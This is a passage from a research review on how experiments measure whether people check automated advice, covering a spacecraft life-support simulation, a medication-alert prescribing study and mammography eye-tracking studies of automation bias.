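Questionnaires do not fill the gap either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured how much people said they relied on an AI system, how often they followed its advice, and how often they used its explanations and the underlying evidence. Self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice, and was higher among people who used the explanations more and lower among those who used the evidence more. An agreement rate would not have shown whether people used the explanations or the evidence.

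Many reliance experiments also give participants little to check the advice against. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study had a hotel review and a verdict on it, with no booking record or second source to consult. They could reread the review, but the data would not have distinguished a careful rereading from an idle pause. To study verification, researchers need a task with an independent source of evidence, such as a gauge or a drug reference, and a record of whether people consulted it before they decided.

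## How has verification been recorded in control-room and prescribing experiments?

Dietrich Manzey's research group in Berlin uses a simulated control room that records every time someone checks the machine's advice. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the software similarly logged every visit to the drug reference. The logs show that many of the people who followed wrong advice had looked at the evidence against it.

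### A control room with hidden readings

In the simulated task, AutoCAMS, the participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. An alarm then turns red, and an automated aid names the fault. If the diagnosis is right, the repair takes 60 seconds. If it is wrong, the alarm stays red and the participant has to control the system by hand until they find the real fault. Throughout the task, they also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, as side tasks.

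The computer hides the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that would confirm or refute the diagnosis. Clicking on one reveals it for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could work out in advance which readings a person needs to be sure of a diagnosis. Simple faults need two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest need two readings and two interventions in the system to see how it responds.

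Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, took two measures of checking from this log. The first, verification time, is the number of seconds from the alarm until the participant accepts or rejects the diagnosis, correctly or not. The second is the percentage of the necessary readings that the participant opens in that interval. Someone who opens three of the four readings that a fault requires scores 75%.

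Verification time is the weaker measure, because it includes everything else the person does in those seconds. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three versions of the aid, one of which carried out the whole repair once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis. People with this version sent the right repair order after about 21 seconds, against 28 for the others, but opened about the same share of the necessary readings. They may have checked faster, or the others may have spent the extra seconds thinking about repair steps they had to do themselves.

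Knowing which readings are necessary also keeps researchers from mistaking efficient checking for complacency. Over three 40-minute blocks, participants opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they went on opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues concluded that participants had learned to check more efficiently, whereas a researcher who only counted clicks would have concluded that they were growing complacent. Participants did check slightly less where it took more work, completing 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest.

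The log is unusually complete for a study of checking, because nobody can know the current nitrogen flow from memory. A participant who never opens that reading after the alarm has not checked it. However, hiding the readings also changes the task. In Skitka's flight task, the gauges were in view and a participant could notice an odd one by accident, whereas in AutoCAMS people see only what they decide to look at. The researchers also trained participants for hours and told them to cross-check every diagnosis, so scores above 90% may reflect obedience to that instruction more than doubt about the aid.

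### What an early failure changed

Reichenbach and colleagues studied whether seeing the aid fail makes people check it more. They trained 88 engineering students for about four hours, tested them, and divided them into four groups of 22. The aid gave every group a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after five correct diagnoses in two groups and 20 in the other two. One group of each pair had also seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start.

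In the long sessions, for faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among those who had not. Verification time did not differ. Across all four groups, 4.5% of the students who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had not.

The breakdown by group weakens the case that these results form a single causal chain, in which an early failure makes people check more and the extra checking prevents the later error.

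| | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis, short session | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis, long session |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Reichenbach and colleagues give checking figures only for the long sessions, where the two groups made almost the same number of errors. Nearly all of the difference in errors comes from the short sessions. An early failure may well prevent errors by making people check more. It could also make them read more attentively without opening more readings, which the percentage of readings opened would not measure.

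The students also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust fell sharply after the early failure, then rose slowly as the aid gave repeated correct diagnoses. Checking stayed high throughout, so someone who had only the trust ratings would have wrongly expected the students to check less as the session went on.

### Looking but not seeing

Of the 88 students, 11 accepted the final wrong diagnosis. To find out why, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. The researchers sorted the errors using the log and this kind of questioning, which is called a recall probe.

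| Log and answers | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open every necessary reading | 6 |
| Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what they had seen | 4 |
| Opened every necessary reading, reported the contradiction, and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared, despite having opened both, according to the log. The student in the last row could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

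Reichenbach and colleagues call the middle row "looking but not seeing". They had seen signs of it before, and it resembles inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. These four students are like the doctor who skims the drug reference, and the student in the last row is like the doctor who finds the error but obeys the alert. The log does not show whether the other six doubted the aid but decided not to finish checking, or never doubted it.

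The recall probe tests memory, so it can't fully establish what someone saw. A student could have read the low flow correctly, failed to see what it meant, and a minute later misremembered it as the value that the diagnosis implied. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, 73 recalled all the readings they had checked. The questions were evidently answerable, but those 77 had a good reason to remember the reading that had exposed the error. The four-out-of-five result also comes from a tiny sample, and a larger one is hard to collect because the questions reveal what the researchers are interested in and so work only once per person.

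The second of the two experiments that Manzey and colleagues report is this same study of 88 students, so it should not count twice. The first had 56 students. Fourteen diagnosed faults without an aid, and 42 used one of the three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the version of the aid made no significant difference. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard.

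Eleven of those 18 students had opened every necessary reading. This experiment had no recall probe, but the log recorded how long each student spent per reading. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues infer that the students who accepted it never noticed the contradiction, since people who had noticed and dismissed it would presumably have slowed down too.

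That inference seems reasonable, although they did not consider these data conclusive and ran the second experiment partly for that reason. However, the pace does not explain why some students missed the error. People probably look longer because they have noticed something odd, so telling them to look longer at every reading might not help them notice it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an earlier experiment by the same group, in which complete checks were far less common among the people who made errors.

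| Experiment | Students with an aid | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Of these, opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | About 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 | 5 (45%) |

The percentages in the last column depend partly on how thoroughly people check in general. The students in the 2008 experiment opened only about 60% of the relevant readings, so most of those who went wrong had not finished checking. When almost everyone opens almost all the relevant information, a larger share of the errors must come from failed checks. None of these percentages can therefore be treated as the typical share of automation bias that comes from looking but not seeing.

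### Checking for an alarm that never came

When an aid fails to raise an alarm, there is no diagnosis to verify, so Bahner and colleagues measured how well people checked on the alarm separately from how well they checked the diagnosis. For the alarm, they counted clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault began. For the diagnosis, they calculated the share of relevant readings that each person opened after the alarm.

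During training, about half of the students experienced two faults that did not set off the alarm. The others were only warned that the aid could fail. In the main session, the students who had experienced missed alarms made 19.1 clicks per minute while nothing seemed wrong, compared with 14.4 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in that session, 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms failed to notice, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned. When it missed another fault later, the two groups failed to notice at similar rates (18% and 22%), presumably because by then everyone had seen the aid miss a fault.

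But the training had no measurable effect on how the students checked diagnoses, or on how many accepted a wrong one. They had learned that the alarm could fail, but apparently drew no conclusion about the rest of the aid. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat checking as a single habit. Recording how people verify the advice they receive may reveal little about whether they look for problems the system has missed.

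### What the prescribing log recorded

The prescribing experiment included both kinds of failure in the same scenarios, because its incorrect alerts flagged a safe medicine and missed the one dangerous medicine on the patient's list. The 120 students also prescribed with correct alerts, which flagged the dangerous medicine, and with alerts they knew were off. They had to enter three medicines for some of the nine patients and eight for others. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

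The alert itself contained a link to the reference entry for the flagged medicine, and students could also open any entry from the prescribing screens. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, went back to the log to find out who had done so. They left out the third of the scenarios in which a pop-up task had interrupted students while they were reading the reference. (The original analysis had found that these interruptions made no difference to errors, and nor did the length of the list.)

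| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |
| Opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | 47.1% | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Share of task time spent reading references | 34% | 18.2% | 26.6% |

The error rates come from the 2017 paper and include the interrupted scenarios. The figures on checking come from the 2019 paper. The reading times cover only the scenarios in which the student opened at least one reference, about 65% of the total, and some of those are missing because of a software fault. The true share of time spent reading was lower in all three conditions, because scenarios in which the student opened nothing would count as zero.

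Comparing the two papers also reveals a small problem in the count of commission errors. In the uninterrupted scenarios with incorrect alerts, students left out the safe medicine 160 times. In 13 of those cases, though, the false alert against it never appeared. An alert appeared only after a student had entered the medicine, so these students had probably left it out from the start. These cases make up about 5% of the 240 scenarios, close to the rate at which students left out the safe medicine when there were no alerts.

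### Why a missing alert reduced checking and a correct one did not

Students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine about as often with correct alerts as with no alerts, but only a third as often with incorrect alerts. Yet students saw much the same thing when they entered the medicine in the incorrect-alert and no-alert scenarios, because no warning appeared in either.

The conditions differed in whether students had reason to think that the system was checking for errors. When the alerts were off, students knew that any checking was up to them, and the researchers had advised them to use the reference. When the alerts were on, students could take the absence of an alert as a sign that the medicine was safe. A correct alert gave them a new reason to check, because it named the dangerous medicine and linked to its entry in the reference. A false alert did the same for a safe medicine.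 Students still checked when a false alert appeared, but mostly where it pointed, and they opened the reference for the flagged medicine in 48.9% of these scenarios.

This would also explain why students with correct alerts spent the smallest share of their time on references, even though they opened the entry for the dangerous medicine almost as often as students without alerts. Presumably they read less about the other medicines on the list, but this is a guess, because Lyell and colleagues do not report how often students opened those entries. If the guess is right, correct alerts also reduced checking, but only for medicines that happened to be safe.

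Another possible explanation is that, after a few patients, students noticed that each patient had exactly one dangerous medicine. A false alert would then have seemed to identify that patient's one problem, and the student would have stopped looking. In that case, the false alert would have caused much of the drop in checking, and the missing alert less. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because incorrect support always combined a missing alert with a false one. A scenario with a missing alert and no false one would have helped to separate them. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in more general terms.

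### Errors after opening the right page

Some students opened the right reference and still made the error. For the dangerous medicine, the 2019 paper reports that this happened with 35% "of participants" when there were no alerts and 46% when the alerts were incorrect. For the false alert, it reports 45.9%. But its tables show that these are percentages of the scenarios in which a student had opened the right reference. Each student completed two scenarios of each type, so the same student can be counted twice.

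| | Right reference opened | Errors among these | Right reference not opened | Errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, no alerts | 113 | 40 (35.4%) | 127 | 73 (57.5%) |
| Dangerous medicine, correct alert | 106 | 8 (7.5%) | 134 | 12 (9.0%) |
| Dangerous medicine, missing alert | 37 | 17 (45.9%) | 203 | 168 (82.8%) |
| Safe medicine, false alert | 111 | 51 (45.9%) | 116 | 96 (82.8%) |

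The last two rows show the same percentage by coincidence, as the counts behind them are quite different. With a missing alert, for example, 17 of 185 errors (9%) happened after a check, so the 46% is not the share of errors that followed a check.

Opening the right reference counts only as attempted verification. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had made sure that the entries gave clear and sufficient information. But the measure records only whether a student opened the reference, so a student who glanced at the page for a second counts the same as one who read all of it. Eye tracking, which some radiology experiments use, would at least record where on the page the student looked. The 51 students' decisions after a false alert could reflect a missed line, a misunderstanding, or a choice to follow the alert despite the information in the reference.

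Lyell and colleagues suspect that the students looked but did not see, partly because of the Berlin experiments. They also cite a separate analysis of the same students, which found that those who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower cognitive load, meaning they put less mental effort into the task. But it found no such difference for students who obeyed the false alert, and obeying it accounts for most of the failed checks in scenarios with incorrect alerts. So the explanation is better supported for omission errors than for commission errors.

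False alerts may also be harder to check than correct ones, because a student can confirm that a medicine is dangerous by finding one relevant warning, but to refute an alert they have to read enough of the entry to be confident that none applies. Some students may have found nothing to support the alert and left the medicine out anyway because that felt cautious. Without a recall probe, there is no way to tell these students from those who read carelessly.

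An unopened drug reference is also harder to interpret than a reading left hidden in the control room, because a medical student may already know the answer. With no alerts, students avoided the dangerous medicine in 54 of the 127 scenarios in which they did not open its entry. When a false alert appeared, they kept the safe medicine in 20 of the 116 scenarios in which they did not look it up. Some of these students may have been lucky or inattentive and others probably recognised the drug, but the log records only that they did not consult the reference.

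In both rows of the table with incorrect support, the error rate was 83% when students did not open the right page and 46% when they did, which suggests that opening it prevents errors. Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that less checking causes more errors. Reading the correct answer probably helped some students, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the students chose whether to look. Eleven of them never opened a reference, while 34 opened at least one in every scenario. Careful students probably check more and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. In the simpler scenarios with no alerts, the difference was small and not statistically significant (40% errors with the reference opened, 52% without). To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to assign some students at random to see the reference.

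### Reading times and typed reasons

Reading time is more informative than a yes-or-no record of verification, and it differed between students who made errors and those who did not. With incorrect alerts, students who kept the safe medicine spent 29.7% of their time on references, compared with 23.6% for those who left it out. Across all conditions, students who avoided the dangerous medicine spent 28.4% of their time on references, compared with 24.7% for those who prescribed it. Lyell and colleagues conclude that verification is a matter of degree, which is surely right. But the measure combines time spent on all references, so a student who spent a long time reading the wrong entry would still have a high percentage.

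The percentage of task time spent on references can also mislead when tasks differ in length. Students spent 33.6% of their time on references for patients with three medicines and 19.5% for patients with eight, but the median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight. Multiplying these figures gives about 55 seconds of reading with three medicines and 63 seconds with eight. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average from a statistical model, but it suggests that students read for about as long in both cases and so spent less time per medicine when there were eight.

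The best evidence of successful verification in the prescribing experiment comes from the reasons students had to type when they overrode an alert to keep a flagged medicine. Lyell and colleagues quote some of these reasons in the 2017 paper. One student who overrode a false alert wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information". This student had evidently checked the reference and found that it did not support the alert. Others wrote that the patient took the medicine regularly or needed it for a particular condition. These reasons may be true, but they do not establish that the alert is false, and students gave the same kinds of reason when they overrode correct alerts.

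Students did not have to give a reason for removing a medicine, so there is no similar evidence for those whom the false alert misled. Asking for a reason in both cases would have helped separate students who never looked from those who looked but misunderstood and those who knew the alert was false. But having to give a reason might also have made students check more carefully than they would on a ward.

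## What do radiology experiments show about checking and reliance?

Radiologists can check an AI system's advice about an X-ray against the image itself, which is on the screen from the start. Researchers therefore cannot log checks as they did in the prescribing and control-room experiments, where participants had to open a drug reference or reveal a hidden reading. Some researchers have instead used eye-tracking cameras to record where radiologists look.

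Most of these experiments use mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In screening, a reader, usually a radiologist, examines two views of each breast and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. AI systems mark suspicious regions on the image and usually give each one a score, where 100 is the most suspicious.

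Such a system can raise a false alarm by marking healthy tissue, or give false reassurance by leaving a cancer unmarked. The reader knows that the system has analysed the whole image, so an image without marks amounts to advice that the breast is normal. A reader who follows that advice and misses a cancer makes an omission error, like the students who prescribed a dangerous medicine when no alert appeared. False reassurance is also harder to check than a false alarm, because the reader has to search the whole image instead of a marked area.

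### A large effect without a baseline

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for breast images (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

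| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists read all 50 mammograms with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate they would have been without one. The two columns of percentages also cover different mammograms, not just different advice. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were hard to classify, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong anyway. Right suggestions may also have raised accuracy to around 80%, in which case part of the gap between the columns comes from good advice helping rather than bad advice harming.

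Difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points, and there is some direct evidence that the suggestions influenced the radiologists. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists leaned towards it more than the very experienced ones did (4.0 against 1.2 on the experiment's measure of bias). But these figures aren't enough to calculate how many of the wrong ratings the suggestions caused, or to establish that experience makes people resist bad advice. The very experienced radiologists may simply have been better at classifying those 12 mammograms.

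*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the experiment has strong internal validity because it compares each radiologist with themselves. That seems generous, since this controls for differences between radiologists but not between mammograms. The review rightly warns against applying the percentages to practice, where the system would be real and would presumably err less often than 12 times in 40.

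A newer experiment led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan does include an unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. The first reading was unaided, the second included AI recommendations, and the third added heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they recorded their own answer first, they gave up a correct answer for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

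These rates suggest that recording an answer first gives little protection, but they come from different formulas. Only the first rate includes mistakes the radiologists would have made alone, and the second would be higher if it excluded the cases they initially got wrong. Unaided, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the unaltered cases. If their first answers on the altered cases were about as accurate, they gave up roughly 39% of their correct first answers. The heatmaps cut both reported rates by about half, although the radiologists were by then reading the same mammograms for the third time.

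### Missed cancers and false marks

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested false reassurance and false alarms separately. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system, which marked any region scoring 10 or more out of 100.

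The researchers chose cases where the system often failed. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue in another 14. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and left six healthy cases unmarked.

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity, 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity, 14 healthy cases the AI marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
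| Fixation duration, healthy cases the AI marked | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

With 14 cases of each kind, a sensitivity of 71% means finding ten of the cancers, and 39% means finding five or six. The typical reader therefore missed four or five cancers with the AI that they could find without it. The same reader cleared three of the 14 falsely marked healthy women without the AI and five or six with it.

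Press coverage of the full paper, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026, misreported some of these results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the difference in sensitivity as 32 percent, but it is 32 percentage points, or a relative fall of 45%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the fixation durations for the missed cancers, whereas Taib and colleagues' abstract reports them for the falsely marked cases.

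The same people read the same images with and without AI, which gives this experiment the baseline that Dratsch and colleagues' experiment lacks. But everyone read without AI first, and no comparison group read the cases twice without AI, so the fall in sensitivity includes the effects of anything else that changed between the sessions. This matters more than usual here because of the results on the falsely marked cases.

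### Why false marks made readers less suspicious

Readers recalled fewer of the women with marks on healthy tissue when they saw the marks, although one would expect such marks to make recall more likely. Hall concludes that radiologists' scepticism towards AI marks is reasonably well calibrated, but the scores suggest another explanation.

AuntMinnie reproduces an example from the paper, a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with the AI. A score of 35 is a weak warning. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a system from the same company and counted an examination as positive only at 40 or more, a threshold set to match the specificity of an average radiologist. By that standard,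 the AI had correctly judged this mammogram to be normal, so readers who dropped their suspicions after seeing the low scores were following its advice rather than resisting it. If many of the 14 cases were like this one, they are weak evidence of how readers handle false alarms.

Alternatively, readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second session. That would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as Taib and colleagues found. Sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked would help test this explanation, because a general reluctance to recall should have lowered it there too.

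Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger set of images. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Two of them read each case. If either flagged a case, the radiologists settled it by discussion.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
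| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

When the radiologists used the AI, their balance of errors became more like the AI's. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. But their correct decisions rose from 562 to 610 because they recalled far fewer healthy women.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two types of automation bias. In the first, radiologists shift towards the AI's trade-off between missed cancers and needless recalls, so one kind of error rises while the other falls. In the second, they follow wrong advice and make more errors of both kinds. The researchers think the first type could be useful if a screening programme chose the trade-off deliberately. Their argument is reasonable if only the total number of errors matters, but a missed cancer and a needless recall are not equally harmful.

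Their breakdown also suggests that the radiologists didn't defer blindly. The radiologist who read every case as second reader reversed 48% of positive readings when the initial suspicion was weak (BI-RADS 3), but only 10% at BI-RADS 4 and none at BI-RADS 5. Of this radiologist's 102 changes from positive to negative, 70 were correct and 32 missed cancers.

### False alarms in other experiments

Other experiments found that false marks can make readers suspect an abnormality, at least among less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. When reading scans that the AI had falsely marked, inexperienced readers rated them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it.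 Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each group had only three readers, but this is better evidence than Dratsch and colleagues' that experience protects against false alarms, because it includes unaided readings for comparison.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, examined both kinds of wrong advice using a different design. Four radiologists acted as second readers, reviewing annotated mammograms from 220 women. The first reader, who made the annotations, was randomly either an AI system or one of five other radiologists, and the annotations looked the same either way. For a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist.

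Across AI and human first readers, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Among the AI's false alarms, they corrected 63% of those on benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits) but only 21% of those on benign masses. That fits the idea that readers can reject a false alarm when they can see a reason to do so in the image.

When first readings were equally wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if the AI had made the error. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as greater scrutiny of AI. Part of the difference may arise because the AI's errors were easier to spot, since the effect came mainly from false alarms and the AI marked many calcifications that a radiologist could recognise as harmless. But knowing the source of the annotations also improved the second readers' decisions,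 so scrutiny probably plays some part.

### What eye tracking records

The eye moves across an image in jumps, with brief rests between them called fixations. Researchers can use fixations to calculate how much of the breast a reader looked at, how soon their eyes reached a lesion (an abnormal area, such as a tumour), and how long they stayed there.

These measures divide missed cancers into three kinds. In a search error, the reader never looked at the cancer. In a recognition error, their eyes passed over it too briefly to identify it. In a decision error, they looked at it for some time but dismissed it. A search error resembles the doctor who never opened the drug reference, and a recognition error is close to looking but not seeing. A decision error is more ambiguous because the reader may have misjudged what they saw, or may have seen something suspicious and deferred to the AI.

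Looking longer doesn't necessarily mean checking better. *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning* cites evidence that radiologists look longer at places where they miss abnormalities than where they correctly find them. The review *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that correct decisions and efficient search generally go with less viewing time. A skilled reader who spots a tumour at once has little reason to keep looking.

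### Less looking and better accuracy

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists using AI could look at less of the breast and be more accurate. Twelve screening radiologists read examinations from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without an AI system.

| | Unaided | With AI | p-value |
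|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. It rose clearly, while the gains in sensitivity and specificity could be due to chance. Coverage is the area within 2.5 degrees of visual angle of a fixation, and it fell by about a seventh. Reading time hardly changed, so the radiologists had shifted more of their attention to the lesions.

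Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was in this set of images. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. The radiologists might have scored even higher by deferring to it more.

But those averages mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Spending less time on tissue because the AI left it unmarked is efficient if the tissue is healthy, but the same behaviour is a failure to verify if the tissue contains a cancer. The total amount of looking can't distinguish between the two.

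The kinds of error are more informative, because a larger share of misses should have been search errors if the AI had discouraged radiologists from looking at unmarked cancers. *Sharper screening: AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the experiment, reports no significant difference in search, recognition or decision errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because the radiologists missed few cancers in total. The sensitivity figures imply 165 misses in 900 unaided readings and 115 in 900 with AI, and the AI had presumably marked many of the missed cancers.

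Coverage doesn't always fall when readers use AI, so a drop in coverage is evidently not a general sign of reliance. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a 2026 pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists saw boxes around suspicious areas while they read. With the boxes, they found lesions sooner and looked at them for longer, but they also took more time overall and covered more of the lungs.

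### How much can the change in gaze explain?

In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers' sensitivity to the cancers that the AI missed fell by 45%, while their fixation rate on those cancers fell by about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Pesapane therefore overstates the eye-tracking result in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, a commentary on the experiment, by writing that it "explained the mechanism" behind the fall in sensitivity.

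AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks. In that time, the two rates come to 11.8 and 11 fixations, a difference of less than one per case. People usually make several fixations a second when they look at a picture, so the count presumably leaves many out. Over all 14 missed cancers, the typical reader made about ten fewer fixations and found four or five fewer cancers.

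A small change could still matter if the lost fixations would have landed on the tumour. But fixations per second is an average for the whole reading and doesn't measure where the reader looked. It can fall while the total number of fixations rises, if the reader takes longer. Hall quotes Taib and colleagues as inferring that "reduced search effort" led to undetected lesions. That is reasonable, but testing it would require knowing how often readers looked at each missed cancer with and without the AI. If they looked at the tumours just as often in both sessions, the AI must have changed how they interpreted the tumours rather than whether they looked at them.

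The falsely marked cases are also evidence against a simple link between looking and accuracy. Fixations in these cases became slightly shorter, by 0.02 seconds, and Taib and colleagues describe a "more superficial review" of the marks, yet specificity improved.

They also report that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling because the readers could not tell when it was wrong. An absence of marks looks the same to them whether the case is cancer or healthy, so reassurance should change how they look at both. The difference most likely arose because the set had only six healthy cases without marks, too few to detect such a small change. The result for missed cancers is also fairly uncertain (p = 0.03, among several comparisons).

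Even complete gaze records cannot show whether a reader doubted the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons when they revised a reading after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category, some said that the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and a similar number said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust was the main reason. People may not know or admit why they changed their minds, but these answers separate two kinds of influence that can't be told apart from the final decision. A trainee who goes back to the image and sees the overlooked finding has checked the advice, whereas one who defers to the AI's score may not have looked again.

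### Reading order, case mix and experience with the tool

The way the system displayed its advice may have partly protected the radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study. They saw an overall risk category for the examination, but the marks appeared only when they clicked a button. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers as suggesting that the radiologists searched as usual first, then turned to the marked regions after clicking. Consistent with this, the radiologists covered more of the breast before clicking than after.

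*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* directly compared searching each mammogram before the computer's marks appeared with seeing the marks from the start. Participants who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. But when the marks were correct, they missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks immediately. Searching first seems to make people less dependent on the marks, whether the marks are right or wrong.

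The mix of cases also affects the results. Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' set had cancer, as did half of those in Gommers and colleagues' set, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Radiologists who see cancer more frequently become more willing to recall women. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, radiologists working without AI had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Other radiologists had earlier read the same mammograms in routine screening, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The routine readers also had patients' earlier images and histories, so the mix of cases may not explain the whole difference.

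In a clinic, unaided readers would therefore probably find fewer than 71% of the cancers that the AI misses, so the AI could not lower their sensitivity by as much. But the system was right in only 32 of Taib and colleagues' 60 cases. Readers who use a system that is nearly always right have better grounds for trusting it, and may search unmarked images less carefully than these ten readers did. The fall from 71% to 39% is good evidence that false reassurance can make readers miss cancers, but a poor estimate of how many more cancers a screening programme would miss because of it.

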